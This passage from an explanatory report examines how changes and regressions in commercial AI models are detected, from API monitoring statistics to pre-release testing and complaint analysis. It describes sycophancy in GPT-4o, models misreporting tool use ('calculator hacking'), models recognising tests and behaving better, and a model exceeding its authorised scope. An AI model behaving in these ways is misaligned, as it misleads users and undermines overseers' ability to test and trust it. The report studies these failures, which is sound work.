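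average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the expected result is zero. In an invented example, two continuations from the same set match in 14 places on average, and two from different sets match in 13, so the statistic is 14 + 14 − 2 × 13 = 2. To find out whether a value is large, the researchers repeatedly compared the original model with itself and noted how often chance alone produced a value that high.

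With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compressed and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services from nine companies with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged 11 services, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

#### Watching the probabilities

For each token of text, some services also return the most likely candidates and the logarithm of each one's probability, so a probability of 40% appears as about −0.9. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt containing only the letter "x" and an answer of one token.

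Simply checking whether the numbers are identical would not work. They fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, because a server processes each request together with other people's, and successive requests may go to different chips. The researchers therefore compare averages:

1. Send the prompt N times before the suspected change and N times after it.
2. For every candidate token, calculate its average log probability in each period. If a token is missing from one list, use the lowest value on that list.
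3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens. This is the test statistic, S.
4. Mix all 2N answers together, split them at random into two groups and calculate S again. Repeat many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the averages for three candidate tokens move from −0.9 to −1.1, from −1.6 to −1.5 and from −2.3 to −2.6. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. If 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.2, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has very probably changed.

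To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training. The accuracy figure below is the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs assume one round of sampling per hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
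|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the algebra questions and log probabilities overlap, so the new method's clear advantage over the questions is its lower price. Price affects whether people keep monitoring. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran an ordinary benchmark on five models four times a day, and its developer gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

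The researchers then watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's hourly answers with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None were among OpenAI's 19 services, which fits the company's claim that it never silently changes its API models. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

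In most of the cases from 2023 to 2026, only the developer knew when a change had gone live. A monitor of this kind can date a change to within about a day, so its record, even unconfirmed, could supply the missing date.

#### Methods from 2026

Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the response. The model then picks between them almost at random, even on the setting that should always choose the most likely word. A very slight change to the model's weights can break the tie, so that one word appears every time.

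The monitor takes three answers to each of five such prompts and compares them with 50 collected earlier. When two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. This would happen on all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks, if the ties are even and independent. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and accuracy in laboratory tests was 0.9.

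In a 23-day trial with daily checks, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavier system that publishes its results on a website. It sends 800 short requests for each measurement, usually every few hours, and adds up the evidence over time. In trials with hourly measurements, it caught a new model version or a compressed copy at the next measurement. A small change in how randomly the model chose its words took 18 measurements to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test for services that relay requests to other companies' models.

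### Changed, but worse?

These tests can detect a difference but can't show whether it matters. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, a change users may never have noticed. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a difference and the change in programming accuracy (R² = 0.392). In some cases, two versions gave very different answers, but nearly all the answers from both were wrong.

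A sensitive monitor would probably have detected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 within a day if it could have sampled ChatGPT, but Altman had announced that update himself. People needed to know that the new version flattered them, and a monitor can't detect that from the probabilities of what follows the letter "x". Public benchmarks measure only the kinds of quality they were designed for, so a programming test would not have caught the flattery either.

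Outside monitoring can also miss a fault that doesn't occur under test conditions. Chauvin and colleagues cite the altered Grok prompts of 2025 as a reason to monitor AI services, but in May and July the faulty instructions were in the prompt for the @grok account on X, and a request sent through the API would presumably not have included them. Most automated tests would probably also have missed Anthropic's idle-session bug of March 2026.

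Rare faults are also hard to detect. When Claude's router was sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a monitor making 24 requests a day would have had about an 18% chance of getting even one bad answer, assuming random routing. One bad answer among 24 would hardly have changed the average.

Providers can also interfere with outside monitoring, deliberately or not. A provider could recognise a monitor's prompts and answer them with the old model, although it would be embarrassing for the provider if this were discovered. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. One-token checks through that gateway stopped working within the hour, though they still worked through OpenAI's own API.

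## Why pre-release checks missed what users saw

A developer can test a model before release, with access to its weights, prompts and code, while outside monitors can test it only once it is public. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran pre-release tests on updates that users later complained about. Their checks fall into seven kinds.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | A fixed set of test prompts | Scores |
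| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Impressions |
| Safety evaluation | Harmful requests and high-stakes questions | A judgement on whether the model is safe enough |
| A/B test | Conversations with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use |
| Code review | The text of a proposed change | Approval or objections |
| Staff use | Employees' everyday work | Complaints from colleagues |
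| Canary deployment | A small share of live traffic | Early signs of faults |

OpenAI describes using the first four on updates to ChatGPT, and Anthropic's accounts of its faults add the other three.

### Offline evaluation

Offline evaluations can only measure what someone thought to test. Before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested the model on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on behaviour, but none of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy.

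OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that OpenAI should test for everything in the Model Spec and also hold a "massive brainstorm session" about failures that might come next. Testing every rule would have covered flattery but hardly the goblins in later models, because few people would think to write a rule about them.

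The way OpenAI assembled the update made the fault harder to foresee. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model, and each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had collected for about two years but apparently never used in this way. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. However, OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so the interaction between the changes explains how the fault arose better than why the tests missed it.

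Anthropic's benchmarks in August 2025 did cover the work that users were complaining about, but the scores barely reflected the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude puts a stray Thai word in a program and the program crashes, it can read the error message, remove the word and pass the test. The benchmark records a success, but a user doing the same task would have seen the Thai word and waited for the repair. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which should catch the same corruption if it returns but would not detect requests that go to the wrong server.

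In spring 2026, offline tests correctly showed that Claude Code was slightly less capable at medium effort, and Anthropic accepted the loss in return for speed. The tests showed no loss from the word limits, even after several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

### Would a sycophancy test have caught the GPT-4o update?

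Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had none three years later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Thacker and a friend quickly built one in response to the screenshots, which had already shown them what to look for. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented their benchmark on 30 April, five days after OpenAI finished rolling out the update.

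Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was less sure that a test would have settled the matter. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he said OpenAI should definitely have tested for sycophancy, then asked what such tests would have shown. He ran his own after the rollback. In his summary in *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded, "We're a long way from making AI behave." These results are a reason to doubt that one sycophancy score would have given OpenAI a clear answer, though an odd result might still have prompted a closer look.

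Myra Cheng, who co-authored a benchmark released after the rollback, says that earlier work looked only at factual agreement or explicit beliefs. VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* quotes her as saying that her team's benchmark also captures flattery based on hidden assumptions. In a test of factual agreement, a user might insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model fails if it agrees. The man who asked ChatGPT about selling "shit on a stick" made no false claim for it to accept, so a model could pass that kind of test and still call his business plan genius.

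Cheng's team found sycophancy in models from several companies. A pass mark that no model meets wouldn't help a company decide whether to launch a new version, so comparing that version with the one it replaces would be more informative.

Pre-release tests can also miss faults when their conditions differ from ordinary use. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that a sycophantic model may change its answer because of subtle differences in wording, so a test with one phrasing of each question could miss the fault. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, and a test without that memory would miss this effect. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the API in 2025, it cautioned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters.

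An older test of factual agreement might have missed the April fault in GPT-4o. A test that used ChatGPT to ask both versions for opinions on bad ideas would probably have shown it, since the difference was obvious even to people who had no old answers to compare.

### Rare faults and small drops

Even a well-chosen test can miss a fault if it includes too few answers. Suppose a fault appears in a proportion p of answers, and testers read n independent answers. The probability that they never see it is

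(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest error rate p that testers could plausibly miss is the one at which the probability of seeing no errors in n answers, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For example, if 300 answers contain no Thai words, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

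Turned around, the rule gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one sighting.

| Fault | Rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, early August 2025 | 0.8% of requests | 375 |
| Codex switching language mid-answer | Under 0.25% of sessions | More than 1,200 |
| A fault in one message in 200,000 | 0.0005% of messages | 600,000 |

Seeing a fault helps only if the tester recognises it, and a slightly worse answer from the wrong server is not obvious the way a Korean word in an English answer is.

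This calculation helps explain why checks missed the rare faults in Claude and Codex, but it cannot explain why they missed the flattery, which was common. Even if only one answer in 20 had been noticeably fawning, a tester who read 100 answers would have had a 0.6% chance of seeing none. OpenAI's testers spent a good deal of time with the new model and did notice that something was off.

A small drop in a score raises a different statistical problem. Anthropic gave no starting score for its 3% drop, so take a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved. The usual formula for the number of tasks per version is

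n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real drop at 80%. For a drop from p₁ = 0.70 to p₂ = 0.67, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,750 tasks for each version. At 50 tasks a day, MarginLab's public tracker would need 75 days to run that many.

Developers need fewer tasks if they give both versions the same ones, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If 6% of the tasks are solved only by the old version and another 3% only by the new one, about 780 shared tasks would be enough to detect the 3-point drop. That is still a lot when each task is a long programming job.

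Running many different tests also produces more false alarms, so a 3% drop on one test in a broad set might be chance. That was somewhat less likely here because the score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also risked little by acting on weak evidence, since it could remove the instruction without retraining.

### Expert testing

People can notice faults that no test covers. At OpenAI, experienced model designers talk to each new version before launch, a step staff call a "vibe check". They know the Model Spec well, but they also rely on judgement and taste.

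The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was called HH internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the vibe check was the job of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told them that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

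OpenAI's postmortem describes a vague warning from hands-on testing. Testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was "slightly" off.

The two accounts could both be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but nobody listed it as an objection in the formal review. Some testers may also have described the flattery as "tone and style." The newspaper says the Slack channel existed before the launch decision but gives no date for it. If the channel did exist by then, OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound less specific than it was. OpenAI has a reason to remember the warning as vague, because that makes its decision look more reasonable, while the team that gave the warning looks better if it was precise.

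Whichever account is closer to the truth, the people whose job was to notice such a problem noticed it before the public did.

### Safety evaluation

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. For potential frontier models, OpenAI also checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had people deliberately try to make those models and risky new products misbehave, a practice called red teaming. A personality update to GPT-4o would not necessarily have qualified for red teaming.

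Safety tests for malicious use or forbidden content would not flag praise for a poor business plan. OpenAI's other safety tests were more relevant because they included questions about suicide and health. A message from a user who has stopped taking their medication might well belong among those questions. But a test for dangerous medical advice could still pass an answer that congratulates the user without giving any advice.

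OpenAI had some tests of a model's own misbehaviour, including deception and made-up facts, but it used them more to track progress than to stop releases. Even if it had added a sycophancy test to these tests in early 2025, a poor score might not have delayed the update.

### A/B testing and the decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They picked a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

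According to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for the company.

An A/B test measures what users like, and many users like flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers. The test also had nearly the same bias as the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for earning a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the result was good. When its teams examined HH after the rollback, they concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

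Averages can also hide strong dislike. If 60 out of 100 testers slightly prefer a new version and 40 find it unbearable, the new version wins, and the 40 then complain online. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the A/B testers had liked HH but that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Testers also saw only their own answers. A compliment that seems pleasant on its own can look ridiculous once users see screenshots of many strangers receiving the same one.

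HH did well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, but OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison considers the decision to put those results ahead of the testers' vibe checks the biggest mistake in the whole affair.

The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Testers presumably dislike something about most new versions, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. The order of events may have made it even harder to object. OpenAI lists expert testing before the A/B test, but the newspaper reports that the vibe check came afterwards, when HH was already the favourite.

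*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* proposes giving the testers a veto. If they agree that something is off, the company must find out what it is before launching. This seems reasonable, because a vague feeling would only have to trigger an investigation, not outweigh the data. In this case the investigation would probably have been short, since OpenAI's teams met about HH on Monday 28 April and the company had published its explanation by that Friday.

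### Code review

Reviewers can catch a bad change only if they see it. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review and gave Grok instructions about South Africa, so we can't tell from that case whether a reviewer would have objected.

In July, an update to Grok revived old instructions. If the old text was already stored elsewhere in the code, a reviewer who read only the new lines might also have missed it. xAI could have run its later experiments on the instructions before release, but only if someone had known they were active again. According to Engadget, xAI has since removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system.

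The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, got past several human and automated reviews, as well as unit and end-to-end tests. The mistake was in how three systems interacted, so a reviewer who read the code for only one of them could have found nothing wrong. The bug took effect only from the second message after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that resumed an old session and checked only the first reply would have passed.

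During its investigation, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic therefore began giving the reviewer access to more of its code. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

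Reviewers can't predict every effect of a prompt by reading it. The limit of 25 words between tool calls was short and clear, but nothing in its wording would have shown a reviewer that it would make Claude write worse code.

### Staff use

Employees who use their own product every day may run into problems that no test covers. Anthropic's programmers use Claude Code heavily, but many were using a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had.

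Two unrelated experiments then hid the caching bug from the company's engineers. One ran only inside the company and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, engineers often saw nothing wrong even when they deliberately tested the public version.

Staff use was better at catching GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, which employees noticed before release, than at catching the caching bug. A verbal habit can turn up in almost any long conversation, so employees can notice it even if they don't use the product exactly as customers do. The caching bug appeared only after an idle hour, and only in some configurations.

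### Canary deployment

Anthropic also releases changes to small groups of users before everyone else. This works well for catching crashes, because failed requests show up in the error statistics, but a response with worse code counts as a successful request and so doesn't show up there.

Small groups also contain few examples of a rare fault. If a canary release receives 1% of the traffic and a fault affects 0.8% of its requests, the fault affects only one in 12,500 of all requests. Because of Anthropic's privacy controls, engineers could rarely examine those cases unless an affected user suspected a change and sent feedback.

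Developers also have to wait long enough between rollout stages to hear from users. The most popular complaints about HH appeared on the weekend after OpenAI had finished the rollout, too late to catch the problem in a smaller group before it reached everyone else.

### Which explanation fits which case

These failures may have happened because developers measured the wrong thing, overruled a correct warning, or ran tests that were too unlike real use.

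The GPT-4o update supports both of the first two explanations, the missing test and the overruled warning. OpenAI had measured user preference but not sycophancy, so its testers had only an impression to set against the numbers. A sycophancy score might have made their objection much harder to dismiss. But the testers had noticed the problem without one, and OpenAI could have delayed the release on their objection alone, so the overruled warning was the more direct cause.

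The word limits in Claude Code are the clearest example of measuring the wrong thing. Nobody is known to have warned against them before release, and a broader set of ordinary tests revealed a drop in performance. This explanation also partly fits the Claude faults of August 2025. Anthropic was measuring roughly the right ability, but its tests were too noisy and gave Claude full marks when it corrected its own errors.

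The lower effort setting is a partial exception, because Anthropic's tests correctly showed a small loss of ability and no staff are known to have objected beforehand. The company misjudged how much its customers would mind. A larger benchmark could have measured the loss more exactly, but it would not have predicted their reaction.

The best explanation for why Anthropic missed the caching bug is that its tests differed from real use. The bug passed many checks because none of them recreated a returning user's session in the public version. Grok's July fault may have been missed for the same reason. Its instructions did the most damage in threads that already contained hateful posts, so a tester who asked a few ordinary questions might have seen only ordinary answers. xAI has published too little about its testing to be sure. The skipped review is enough to explain the May case.

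No test can match everything users do, but a developer can test for the condition behind the caching bug by leaving a session idle for an hour. The gap between testing and real use is hardest to close when nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

### Reforms and their results

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models early. It had already said in its first statement that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

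The plan to let impressions block a launch directly addresses the HH decision. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomes the plan but argues that alpha versions also need proper testing, because they are in effect already releases. It also notes that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, so the pressure towards flattery could return.

#### Replaying real conversations

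A later reform tries to make the tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Take recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
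4. Use automated graders to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts in real traffic and compare them with the predictions.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15.

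*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind the announcement, compares this replay method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing tests did so in 7, about what chance would give.

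The replay did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not better overall by the researchers' main statistical measure. Many of the rates had hardly moved, which favours a forecast of no change. The replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories that did change substantially, and these categories matter most for catching a regression.

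The replay method's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When they applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, they found that it would have revealed the problem before that model's release. The method can therefore detect a new fault but badly underestimate how common it will be. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, especially in how tools behave, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

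Replayed conversations also avoid the problem that models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones, but it classified almost all of the traditional evaluations as tests.

#### What a replay could have caught

Replaying past ChatGPT conversations with HH would probably have produced plenty of flattery, because users were already asking about their plans and worries. But HH might have passed again if the graders had checked only for forbidden content and deception, without counting flattery as a fault.

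The method normally generates a single answer, so it would have been less useful for the Claude Code caching bug, which caused problems over many turns. The main study also left out coding sessions and conversations with attached files. In a separate experiment, OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions and had another model imitate the tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, its imitation was almost impossible to tell from the real thing. This makes coding sessions easier to test, although employees' sessions may differ from customers'.

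OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the test, using public conversations instead of a company's private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), predictions based on 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Outsiders would still need access to a model before its release to use this as an early warning.

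#### A release that did not happen

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In April 2025, the company had released HH despite its testers' doubts. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that exceeds its authority poses a more obvious danger than one that flatters people, and OpenAI had already dealt with serious incidents involving its agents in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether the company would now delay a popular model because a few experienced testers thought it felt slightly off.

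## What makes detection fast or slow

The table lists regressions that an update caused or probably caused, from the shortest exposure window to the longest. Where it gives two figures for Grok's July fault, the first counts from xAI's start date and the second from the update Musk announced on 4 July. It leaves out episodes that nobody has tied to an update, such as Grok's gibberish in August 2026.

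| Regression | Layer changed | Channel | Noticing delay | Acknowledgement delay | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | Public replies on X | Under 1 day | Under 2 days | Under 1 day |
| Claude Code fault, January 2026 | Harness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2 days |
| Grok's praise for Musk, November 2025 | Probably weights | Public replies on X | About 1 day | 2 days | About 3 days |
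| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | System prompt, through other code | Public replies on X | Under 16 hours, or 2 days | Under 1 day, or 2 days | 16 hours, or 4 days |
| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | System prompt | Staff tests | Unknown | Unknown | 4 days |
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Weights | X and Reddit | 1–2 days | 0–1 days | 5 days |
| o4-mini content flags, June 2025 | Probably weights | Automated monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Under 7 days |
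| Claude's corrupted output, August 2025 | Serving infrastructure | User reports | Unknown | At most 5 days | 3–8 days |
| Claude Code's discarded reasoning, March 2026 | Harness | Bug reports | Unknown | At most 28 days | 15 days |
| Claude's wrong candidates, August 2025 | Serving infrastructure | User reports | Unknown | At most 14 days | 9–18 days |
| Grok's image edits, December 2025 | Harness | X | Days | Unknown | At least 15 days |
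| GPT-5.2's shortened Extended thinking, January 2026 | Harness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 days |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Harness | GitHub and social media | At most 4 days | 46–50 days | 34 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025 | Serving infrastructure | User reports | Days | About a month | 30–44 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, November 2023 | Weights | Forums and X | 17–22 days | 9 days | At least 75 days |
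| Codex's missing settings, October 2025 | Harness | Bug report | At most 99 days | 1 day | At least 100 days |
| GPT-4o's milder flattery, March 2025 | Weights | X | At most 22 days | At least 7 days | Over 4 months |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Weights | Staff, then Hacker News | About 4 months | 50 days | About 5 months or more |
| Grok's line on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | X | Unknown | Under 1 day | Unknown |
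| Codex switching languages, autumn 2025 | Serving infrastructure | Bug reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Claude Code fault of January 2026 became public in the Hacker News discussion of MarginLab's daily tracker. Thariq, from the Claude Code team, wrote that a harness fault was introduced on 26 January and that the team rolled it back on the 28th, as soon as they found it. A two-day fault can hardly explain the tracker's drop of about 4% over a month, because the score would have had to fall by 60 points on both days to lower a 30-day average by four points.

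Eleven rows have a usable noticing delay, and in seven of them users complained within days. Users complained early about Claude's misrouted requests and Claude Code's lower effort setting, but Anthropic took about a month to admit the routing problem and about seven weeks to admit that the lower setting was a mistake. A single affected user can post the first complaint, but the developer then has to work out whether it points to a new fault or is just one of the many complaints users make every day.

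### How a fault gets lost among other complaints

Some people will think a model has got worse even when it hasn't changed. One commenter on Hacker News wondered whether they had just had a lucky few weeks, supposing that each prompt had a 2% chance of going badly wrong. At that rate, if 100,000 people each sent 50 prompts a week for two weeks, about 2,900 of them would have a sincere and fairly convincing story of decline, because by chance alone they would get no bad answers in the first week and at least three in the second.

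Let b be the number of these background complaints on an average day, and s the number of extra complaints that a fault causes. After t days the fault has added about st complaints. The background total is about bt, but it varies by chance. If people complain independently of one another, the standard deviation (the typical size of that variation) is √(bt). The excess stands out by z standard deviations when

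st = z√(bt), which gives t = z²b/s².

A developer might choose z = 3, because an excess that large would occur in only about one check in 740 if the background had not changed. The table uses z = 3 and an invented background of 400 complaints a day.

| Extra complaints a day | Days until the fault stands out | Background complaints by then | Standard deviation | Extra complaints by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
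| 40 | 2.25 | 900 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 900 | 360,000 | 600 | 1,800 |

If a fault affects a twentieth as many requests and causes a twentieth as many complaints, the wait is therefore 400 times as long. But someone would post the first complaint about the smaller fault within half a day on average. Users can therefore notice a fault within hours while the company takes months to acknowledge it, even if the company takes complaints seriously.

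Real figures for b are scarce. A Hacker News commenter mentioned 80 Reddit posts a day about degraded models, which may have been a loose figure, and OpenAI's Codex team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day after asking for them. The background also changes with usage. Tibo reports that more people were using Codex in autumn 2025, and using it more often. If 5% growth raises the background from 400 complaints a day to 420, the extra 20 will hide a fault that causes two a day, no matter how long anyone counts. A developer can correct for this by dividing complaints by sessions, but outsiders rarely know the number of sessions.

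### The misrouting fault as a test

Claude's routing fault grew while it was live, so it is a rough test of the formula. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose extra complaints rose in proportion, from 2 a day to 40. The fault would not have been visible in total complaints during the 24 days before the traffic change of 29 August. If it had then stayed at its peak, it would have stood out within a few days. To stand out in the first 24 days, it would have had to cause about 12 extra complaints a day.

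Anthropic could not separate the early August complaints from normal variation, and saw negative reports spike on 29 August. This roughly fits the idea that small faults go unnoticed for much longer than large ones. It does not confirm the exact factor of 400, because the 16% rate lasted only an hour and two other faults had by then been adding complaints for several days.

Sticky routing also breaks the assumption that complaints rise in proportion to bad answers. Suppose 10,000 programmers each send 50 requests a day, and 0.8% of the requests, or 4,000, go to the wrong server. If the router scatters them at random, about 3,300 programmers get at least one bad answer, usually only one. If one in 1,000 of them complains, s is 3.3 and the fault stands out after about 330 days. If the router instead sends 80 programmers to the wrong server all day, they are far more annoyed. If one in ten of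 them complains, s is 8 and the fault stands out after 56 days, although the number of bad answers is the same.

Concentration therefore probably helped Anthropic hear about the fault sooner than the 0.8% suggests.

### Symptoms that nobody else reports

People almost never complain about Thai characters in an English answer, so the formula does not apply to that complaint. If people normally report it once every 100 days, the chance of three reports within a day and a half is less than one in a million, so three in that time are enough to show that something has changed. A fault that prompts two reports a day would produce them in a day and a half. If the same two reports a day were mixed in with 400 general complaints about quality, detection would take 900 days.

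Two faults at Anthropic in August 2025 allow a comparison within the same company and month. Anthropic admitted a problem with Opus 4.1, probably the corrupted output, within five days of its start. It took about a month to admit the misrouting of requests, which made answers worse but not visibly corrupted. The comparison is imperfect because the early notice did not mention strange characters, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests the corruption affected.

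Grok's remarks on South Africa were similarly easy to notice because they appeared in replies to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. Platformer argued that this irrelevance made the replies almost certain to backfire, and expected later interventions to become "more subtle, relevant, and personalized". If they do, future cases may take longer to detect than the Grok cases that were noticed quickly.

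A distinctive symptom helps detection only if someone counts it separately. Drug regulators do this with the suspected side effects that doctors and patients report. They often don't know how many people took a drug or how many side effects went unreported, so they can't calculate a true rate from the reports. They can instead use the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a given symptom, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

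A chatbot's developer could compare complaints before and after an update in the same way. For example, if 6 of 200 complaints after the update mentioned foreign characters, compared with 10 of 20,000 before it, the shares would be 3% and 0.05%. The ratio would be 60, even if the total number of complaints had not risen. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove a regression, because publicity about a symptom also encourages people to report it.

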